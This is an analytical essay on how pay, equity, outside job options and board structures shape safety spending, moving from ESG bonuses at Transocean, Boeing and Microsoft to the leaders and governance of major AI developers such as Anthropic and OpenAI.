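*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examines the pay plans of S&P 100 companies and makes two main criticisms of these contracts. One is that the targets usually cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so executives may neglect whatever the targets leave out. For example, a bonus for reducing injuries might lead a manager to move $2 million from testing emergency equipment to preventing falls. Injuries would decline and the manager would get the bonus. The firm would spend as much on safety as before, but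 an explosion would be more likely.

The other criticism is that outsiders can rarely tell whether the targets are hard to meet. Companies often disclose neither the precise goal nor its weight in the bonus, and leave much of the decision about the payout to the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that this makes it easy for executives to collect extra pay that hardly depends on what they do. In a later study of S&P 500 firms, *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett found that executives very rarely missed their ESG targets but missed financial ones much more often.

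The main evidence that the targets are not empty is the improvements that Flammer, Cohen and their co-authors found, such as the fall in emissions after firms adopted the targets. Cohen and colleagues also found that the way firms used the targets across industries and countries was consistent with a real attempt to motivate executives. A high success rate may also mean that executives worked to meet their targets.

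These replies are stronger for emissions than for rare disasters, because a firm can measure its emissions every year and outsiders can check the figure. A firm that neglects the risk of an explosion may have an excellent safety record until an explosion happens.

### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Transocean owned and operated the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, while drilling a well for BP. Eleven people died, nine of whom worked for Transocean. In the proxy statement it sent shareholders the following April, Transocean described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

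The company based this claim on its rate of recordable injuries and deaths per 200,000 hours worked and on a rating of incidents by the harm they could have done. Safety determined a quarter of executives' annual cash bonus. For 2010 they received about two-thirds of the safety part, so they lost roughly a twelfth of a full bonus.

A firm's injury rate can improve even in a year with a disaster. If a firm has 18,000 people, about Transocean's size, and each works 2,000 hours a year, they work 36 million hours in total. Eleven deaths would add only 0.06 incidents per 200,000 hours to the rate. A modest fall in cuts and sprains across the rest of the fleet would offset that.

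The measure had also been falsely reassuring before the explosion. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Preventing falls requires different equipment and skills from preventing blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, so a crew that is very good at preventing falls can still be badly prepared for a blowout.

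After a public outcry, Transocean apologised for the wording of its statement, and its senior executives donated their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families. In 2013 the company agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties. Its owners bore that cost, which was thousands of times larger than the bonuses.

### Boeing's plan after the door plug

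Boeing gave safety much more weight in its bonuses after a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Two months after the blowout, the company told staff that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft business, and financial results the other 40%.

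Boeing's previous plan based 75% of the payout on financial results and 25% on operational goals, which included safety and quality. The defence and services businesses kept that split, but their operational goals would now cover only safety and quality. The plan covered much of the workforce as well as senior executives, which matters in a factory because a mechanic or supervisor may be the first to see that bolts are missing.

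A 60% weight makes a good bonus hard to earn through speed alone, but a firm may still measure the wrong things. Defect counts, for example, can fall because workers make fewer mistakes or because they report fewer of them. The earlier plan also rewarded quality, and it did not prevent the accident.

The new plan's effect is hard to tell because Boeing came under other pressures in the same year. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aircraft makers, capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month and increased its inspections. Boeing also replaced its chief executive, and a strike stopped most of its aircraft production for about seven weeks. In October 2025 the agency let Boeing raise production to 42 a month, which suggests the agency had seen some improvement. The cap had also weakened Boeing's main reason to hurry, since it limited how many aircraft the company could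 build and sell.

### Microsoft's bonuses for security

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. In April 2024 a federal review board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security plans.

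Brad Smith, the company's president, told Congress in June that from July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on the board's assessment of that person's cybersecurity work. If individual performance makes up 30% of the bonus, security determines 10% of it. For an executive whose cash bonus is a tenth of total pay, that is about 1% of total pay.

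Unlike Transocean's injury rate, the assessment relies on directors' judgement. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection therefore applies, because outsiders cannot easily check whether a leader earned the money. But when the danger is rare, judgement allows directors to penalise a leader for a serious weakness before anyone exploits it, while a formula based on past breaches would reward the same leader for being lucky.

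Microsoft's proxy statement of October 2024 gives one example of how much pay an executive loses through this kind of accountability. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June because of the security failures, and it paid him about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. The reduction was about half of the bonus but only about 7% of his total pay, which still rose from about $48 million to $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

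A year after the new rule took effect, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and broke into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. One attack doesn't show that the bonuses failed, since the flaws may predate the rule and nobody knows how many other attacks the company prevented. The same uncertainty makes it hard for directors to decide how much of the security bonus each leader deserves.

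## What do the leaders of AI developers stand to gain or lose?

Few outside jobs could tempt the founders who control AI developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI each own billions of dollars' worth of shares in the company they run, so career concerns probably have little effect on their safety spending. Sam Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind for a parent company that could replace him. Both more closely resemble the managers in studies of ordinary firms, and hired executives and senior researchers resemble those managers even more. Outside options can also affect who runs an AI developer. In November 2023, they helped Altman return to OpenAI days after its board dismissed him.

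### Dario Amodei's shares and pledge

Anthropic paid Amodei, its chief executive, about $17.96 million in 2025. According to Financial Express, this included $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in share units that vest later, $4.03 million in options, and $4.01 million in other compensation, most of it for personal security.

His existing shares matter far more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding before the initial public offering (IPO) at 240.6 million Class A shares. The prospectus gives a total of about 245 million because it includes 4.6 million shares that he can vote but that belong to donor-advised funds, a type of charitable account. Anthropic priced the offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). At that price, his holding was worth about $20 billion. He sold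 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million before tax, so he could easily afford to retire.

Unvested equity gives Amodei little financial reason to stay at Anthropic. Even if none of the share units granted to him from June 2025 onwards or his February 2026 options had vested, they would have been worth about $480 million at the offer price, or 2% to 3% of the value of his holding. He would keep nearly all the rest if he resigned. But he could lose influence. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes through a separate company, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder who quits can lose their place in it.

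The awards that Financial Express describes vest over time, and the share units also required the IPO to go ahead, but none of the awards depends on a safety target. Anthropic can reclaim executives' pay after it corrects its accounts, but a serious safety failure can happen without an accounting error. A lock-up agreement does give Amodei some reason to avoid a reckless release, because it stops the co-founders from selling most of their remaining shares for up to a year.

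Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charitable causes. Amodei owns about 1.8% of its shares. If a delayed release reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, his shares would lose about $180 million in value, but only about $36 million of that loss would be on shares he plans to keep.

The pledge's effect on safety spending depends on how Amodei thinks about the 80% he pledged to charity. If he regards that money as already gone, his financial stake is only a fifth as large, and his own concern about harm should count for more. But he may care a great deal about what charities could do with it, in which case a higher share price would still attract him because it would fund more of their work. His stated reason for the pledge had little to do with safety. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will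 break society".

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, whatever the business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He gave up nothing by making the promise, but breaking it could damage his reputation with employees who joined because they believed it.

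### Sam Altman's missing equity

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI. In a Vanity Fair interview recorded in September 2026, he said that he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run (Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). His reported salary is about $76,000 a year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*

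Altman now calls his decision to go without equity a mistake that has destroyed trust. Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning suggests that refusing payment should improve a leader's image by removing one selfish motive, but people who can't see a financial motive may suspect a worse one. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do interesting, important work and leave a mark.

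Without shares, Altman has less reason to put OpenAI's value ahead of safety, but also less reason to protect that value from a slowly developing disaster. In the simple model of a leader's choice, a smaller stake gives more weight to every other motive, including ambition, concern about harm and the hope of a better position. Altman said OpenAI was willing to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and that if the share price fell after a listing, "then it falls". He would lose almost nothing directly if that happened, but his investors and employees would lose a great deal.

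Sam Altman might profit from rapid AI development even without OpenAI shares. Much of his wealth is in companies such as Reddit, Stripe and Helion, a nuclear fusion company that could become more valuable if AI data centres need much more electricity. He proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a funding round that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation (Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026)). Altman took no part in OpenAI's formal decision, but the proposal made some employees uneasy.

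Sam Altman may also receive equity in OpenAI later. Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?*, which is not a strong source, describes a leaked shareholder list that gives his stake as "TBD" (to be decided). An executive who expects a large grant already has a reason to please the people who will approve it.

Altman is rich enough to retire, and investors would probably fund any company he started. But his job is less protected than Zuckerberg's or Musk's. Some shareholders have privately suggested replacing him with Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Taylor has publicly supported Altman.

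### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk

Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 and runs Google DeepMind as an employee of Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet has to disclose pay for only a few top executives, and its disclosures through 2025 did not include his. His outside options are excellent. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also leads Alphabet's drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and could probably raise billions of dollars for a new company. But he would have to replace the chips, data and staff that Google provides, so leaving might reduce his influence over AI even if it made him richer.

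Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year and no new share awards. He owns about 13% of Meta and has a majority of its votes, so the board cannot keep him out of his job. Like Anthropic's founders, he has promised to give most of his shares away. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give 99% of their Meta shares over their lifetimes to an organisation they control.

Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, so his pay for running xAI now comes through SpaceX. His salary is $54,080. SpaceX has also awarded him one billion restricted shares, which vest in stages only if the company reaches market values of up to $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus*). A second award requires data centres in space with at least 100 terawatts of computing capacity and further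 growth in SpaceX's value (The Straits Times' *SpaceX ties Musk compensation to Mars colonisation goal*). He must still be working for SpaceX when its board certifies that it has met the Mars goal, according to Antena 3's *Elon Musk ar putea primi 1 miliard de acțiuni SpaceX*.

None of these conditions concerns AI safety, and the second award pays Musk to expand computing power. But the goals are too remote to have much influence on a decision about next month's model. IBTimes UK estimates that the Mars award could add $600 billion or more to his wealth. If he thought it had a 1% chance of paying out, it would be worth about $6 billion to him today, compared with roughly $700 billion for the shares he owned before the IPO. He also doesn't need to meet the goals to keep control of the company (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*).

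Musk's best alternative to running one of his companies is to spend more time on another. He has already used this to bargain, by threatening to leave Tesla if its shareholders rejected his pay plan. He could make the same threat to a board that wanted him to spend more on safety.

The table compares how much each leader would lose if a safety delay reduced the value of the developer or its parent company by $10 billion.

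| Leader | Approximate share of the company | Personal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 1.8% | $180 million, or $36 million without the pledged shares |
| Altman | Almost none | Almost nothing directly |
| Hassabis | Undisclosed | Unknown, but probably small |
| Zuckerberg | 13% | $1.3 billion |
| Musk | 40% | $4 billion |

Zuckerberg and Musk would bear far more of the cost of a delay than the other leaders, and more of the loss if an accident destroyed their companies' value.

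### How outside options defeated OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Their legal position was strong because a non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to no shareholders.

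Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. The directors instead tried to keep the company together by proposing a merger with Anthropic, which Amodei rejected (Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025)). They then appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. Altman could therefore continue similar work with many of the same resources, which few dismissed executives can do.

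On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in a public letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs if they wanted to move. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee hoping to sell $1 million of shares had good reason to want him back, whatever they thought of his conduct. Loyalty and self-interest both gave most employees a reason to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much they trusted him.

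Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The share sale later went ahead.

Altman had much less to lose by staying dismissed once Microsoft offered him a job. Microsoft also offered jobs to the staff, which gave the board much more to lose by not taking him back. The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive but could not make the employees stay. If most of them had left, the board would have controlled a company with valuable technology and few people to develop it.

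Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Some reportedly did not want to work for Microsoft, and signing became less risky as more colleagues signed. To find out, the directors would have had to risk losing most of the staff.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still disagree about what happened.

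Trust and safety may have been hard to separate. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If directors can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about those processes, they can't judge whether the company is spending enough on them. According to Business Today, some directors also felt they knew too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals.

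The directors never explained their decision in detail, and more employees might have supported them in an open dispute about a dangerous model. The crisis still shows that an outside employer can weaken a board's power to dismiss a leader by offering jobs to the whole staff. The threat of a mass departure may be less convincing now, because many employees own OpenAI shares that would lose value if everyone left.

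### How easily researchers can move

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ most of their AI researchers in California, which does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Since January 2024, state law has also prohibited employers from putting them in contracts or trying to enforce those signed elsewhere. One exception covers people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up can stop the start-up's founder from immediately starting a competitor.

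The research on court rulings is harder to apply to AI developers because Californian AI researchers could already move freely when OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. There is no earlier period of restricted movement to compare against.

Google DeepMind's staff in London are less free to move to a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some had agreements barring them from working for one for up to a year, while Google continued to pay them. English courts can enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. Because the field changes every few months, a researcher's knowledge may be out of date after a year away. Comparing researchers in London and California could in principle show whether being able to move more easily gives staff more influence over safety, though Google's leaders make many safety decisions for both offices together.

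Competition for researchers became intense in 2025. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta's technology chief called misleading. Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. It also paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The competition continued in January 2026, when OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

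Employers use shares to keep people as well as attract them. OpenAI's share-based pay reached $4.4 billion in one year, apparently 2024, or 119% of its revenue (Muppidi and Mascarenhas, in *AI Investors' Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*). Unvested shares make leaving expensive, but vested shares that employees can sell make it easier. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). After the IPO, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A researcher with $2 million in cash can more easily refuse work that seems dangerous or take a lower-paid job at a non-profit.

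The largest known job offers mostly rewarded skill at building more capable models, so they gave researchers little reason to become known for caution. Other job moves suggest that a developer's reputation for safety also attracts people. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, and many of those engineers may have expected its shares to rise.

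Founding a company can be a more attractive outside option than any job. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. Leaving eventually made each of them a multibillionaire. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion, before it had released a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first large funding round.

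These successes show that a reputation for caution need not deter investors, but all these founders had also helped to build leading AI models. Investors might have paid just as much for that experience if the founders had not been concerned about safety. New companies can also increase the danger that worried their founders, because each one adds competition.

### Researchers who left over safety

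Leaving in protest used to carry an unusual financial risk at OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many was most of their wealth.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he could lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known that they put vested equity at risk. OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his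 equity, but he had no assurance of that when he refused to sign.

OpenAI's agreements could discourage employees from warning others even after they left the company. This affects safety spending because boards and the public rely partly on former employees to learn what safety work a company has neglected.

Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He had trained models at OpenAI and said he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to safety research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

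Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so in future. His resignation is therefore strong evidence of how seriously he took the danger, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had cut its safety spending. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

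Evan Hubinger, who leads research on aligning AI with human intentions at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. A researcher who thinks AI is very dangerous may leave to warn the public or stay to reduce the danger, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried.

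Researchers who leave over safety do not necessarily harm their careers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and embarrassed the company by complaining publicly that his safety team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month and now leads a safety research team there. His case suggests that at least one major employer rewards public concern about safety. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a chief executive whose caution caused the company to fall behind its competitors.

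### Which leaders fit the career-concerns account

Jia and Gao found that making it easier for executives to change jobs raised corporate social responsibility (CSR) only at firms with able chief executives. The effect was stronger where executives could gain more by moving, and weaker where they had unvested equity or where governance was strong. All five leaders are clearly able enough to attract offers, so they differ more on the other conditions.

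| Leader | What leaving would cost | Size of outside prizes | Check on using company money for career reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Some unvested equity and his share of founders' control | Small compared with his holding | Co-founders and the trust's directors |
| Altman | The job itself, but no known equity | Large compared with his OpenAI pay | The non-profit's directors |
| Hassabis | Google's resources and undisclosed equity | Probably large | Alphabet's management |
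| Zuckerberg | Control of Meta, if he gave up his votes | Very small | Weak, because he has most of the votes |
| Musk | Up to 1.3 billion restricted shares | Very small | Weak, because he controls SpaceX |

Zuckerberg and Musk have no obvious future employer to impress with safety spending, though weak governance would let them use shareholders' money to do so. Nobody could offer either a job as valuable as the one he has, and neither needs to fear dismissal. Their safety spending probably depends much more on their own views and what they think is good for their companies. Amodei's board could in principle dismiss him, but he too has little need of another employer.

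Altman fits the account better because he has little equity to lose and a board once dismissed him. But he wants to keep a job he considers the most interesting in the world, and the company that offered to hire him after his dismissal in 2023 was an investor in OpenAI with no obvious reason to reward caution. Hassabis may be the closest match among the five, because Alphabet can replace him and he could plausibly get much more money or independence elsewhere. His scientific reputation also gives him a reason to avoid a serious accident, though without details of his pay it is hard to tell how strongly Alphabet's share price counteracts this.

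Hired executives are an even better match. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, previously worked at Airbnb and two other companies and could plausibly move again. He received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, exercisable at $1.30 each. At the time of the IPO, about 5 million of these were still unvested and worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. Jia and Gao's results suggest that so much unvested equity would weaken any effect of outside offers on his decisions until the options finish vesting in 2028.

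If Rao resigned without what his contract calls a good reason, he would lose all 5 million of his options, but if Anthropic dismissed him without cause, he would get another year of vesting and lose only about 1.5 million of them, worth about $120 million. He would therefore lose much less if he were dismissed for opposing a cut to the safety budget than if he resigned in protest.

Even founders who can't be dismissed need employees who are free to leave. So Flammer and Kacperczyk's explanation of CSR, that firms use it to keep staff and protect secrets, may apply to founders better than Jia and Gao's. A founder who expects good researchers to resign over a cut in safety spending has a business reason not to make it. That reason is stronger if many would leave and if they would be hard to replace. One researcher leaving after four months is unlikely to change a budget, but OpenAI's board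 gave way when more than 700 people threatened to leave together.

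## Who can overrule the leaders of each AI developer on safety?

OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a release that the chief executive has approved, which is the strongest formal check on safety decisions at any of the five developers. At Anthropic, an independent trust chooses most of the directors, but the founders can overrule it if enough employees side with them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answers to Alphabet's management. Nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, or Elon Musk at xAI's parent, SpaceX. No board, trust or committee at any of these companies is publicly known to have stopped a release against the leaders' wishes.

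### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so they must balance owners' interests, other people's interests and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

Directors of an ordinary company can also give up some profit for the public's sake, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that they can do this without trouble mainly when the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can do it openly and on a large scale. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model now, but its safety team wants two more months of tests. An ordinary board that approved the delay would probably defend it as a way to protect the company's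 reputation, while a PBC's board could say that the danger to other people justified the delay.

The PBC's board could also lawfully release the model at once. Neither the statute nor any court ruling specifies how directors should weigh the three interests when they conflict. Directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board that read the safety team's report and preferred the $1 billion would therefore be unlikely to lose a lawsuit.

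Under PBC law, people whom a model might harm cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests. Shareholders can, but at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that threshold is about 24,000 shares, so a few wealthy critics could bring a case. They would still have to show that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, or had done so absurdly.

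A company can also give up its public benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. The status mainly helps leaders who already want to spend on safety, because it protects them from shareholders who object. Whether anyone can make a reluctant leader spend more depends on who elects the directors and what powers they have.

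### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It holds this power through Class T shares, which pay no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were sold. The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect a growing number of directors.

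Anthropic's founders control the election of the other three directors. They jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder who is still a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express, so four of the seven can direct it. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the company alone, unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, who can control theirs. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9% of the votes. The founders also own Class A shares, amounting to about 13% of the company between them, so their total voting power is somewhat above 50.1%.

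The trust cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. To remove him, the trust would have to choose directors willing to dismiss him. If the three directors elected by shareholders backed Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him.

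The trust could find it difficult to remove Dario Amodei. Fried and Reiter counted his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the trust's four directors in April 2026. If she still held that seat, the trust would probably have to replace her before it could remove him. It can apparently remove its directors at any time, although its governing agreement may restrict this.

The trust also has less control over one of its four board seats than over the other three. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the paper with Reiter, explains in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a board committee the founders control can help overrule one of the trust's appointments. The trust's four seats are a bare majority of seven, so if its other three directors opposed the three that the founders elect, the director in the disputed seat would decide. Fried thinks the change weakened the trust's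 authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed.

It is less clear who controls day-to-day decisions about releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Under the versions of Anthropic's frontier safety policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, held that post. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so both bodies had more influence over the rules than over any one release.

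Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters. Neither works for Anthropic, so neither would risk a salary there by disagreeing with Amodei, the chief executive. Reuters did not report that the committee can stop a release by itself. If it can't, its members would have to persuade Amodei or the rest of the board.

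The trust has appointed directors, but it is not known to have removed one or forced a change in safety spending.

### How others can overrule the trust

Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch. It was meant to protect stockholders from trustees who went too far. Anthropic did not publish the size of the required majority, but the trust's legal advisers said it would rise as the company's technology became more powerful.

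Another rule limited the trust's directors. Some board decisions needed either the consent of a particular director chosen by investors or the votes of at least 61% of the directors. Four out of seven is only 57%, so without that consent the trust's directors would have needed a fifth vote. A private agreement with investors listed these decisions. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public.

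For its listing, Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He adds that the number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most have the most votes.

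Employees who pledged large donations may care more about Anthropic's mission than ordinary investors do. But they also work for the founders, and a higher share price would give them more to donate. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a valuable model and the founders disagreed, many employees might side with the founders.

The arrangement protects safety spending well if the founders are more cautious than investors. If investors want to release a model and the founders want to wait, investors cannot replace the directors who support the founders, because investors have at most 49.9% of the general votes. If the trust wants to wait and the founders want to release, the founders' voting power works against caution. Under the old kill switch, the founders owned only about an eighth of the shares, so they would have needed many outside investors to help them overrule the trust.

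The founders' control will end when most of them have left, at which point the Class F and Class E shares will lapse. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Reuters reported that the board will also divide at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. If shareholders elect one group a year, they will need at least two elections to replace most of the directors. Companies once used this method widely to resist hostile takeovers.

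### Doubts about the trustees

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees now choose new members after consulting the company, and each serves a one-year term. Four of the original five had left by January 2026. Short terms and high turnover may make it harder for trustees to learn enough about the company to challenge its managers.

Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about independence. Mowshowitz worries that the trust looks well suited to overseeing a company but not AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The members in 2026 included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.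 They may be excellent judges of managers but would depend on others to evaluate safety tests.

Critics also objected to secrecy. The main complaint in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic's charter was available, but the trust agreement was not. The same critic later reviewed the charter in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the unpublished agreement. The critic acknowledged having no legal training and might have missed a loophole. The prospectus set out the share classes and their votes, which answered some of these questions, and confirmed that others can overrule the trust.

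Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that ordinary directors have too little incentive to put the public first when it matters most. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the design is meant for "key junctures" at which the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond it. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and neither they nor the trust would lose money if a delay reduced the company's value.

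The argument for founders' control is different, because founders do lose money when the share price falls. In its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record partly supports this view. They left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety, and they have pledged most of their wealth to charity. But control that depends on seven people's character has the same weakness that Frazier sees in the trust. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said of the founders' votes that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

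Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, agrees with the company's priorities and expects it to choose safety over making money. He thought this might put off some investors. Few of the questions investment managers asked him before the listing were about governance, which may mean they expected the governance structure to cost them little.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

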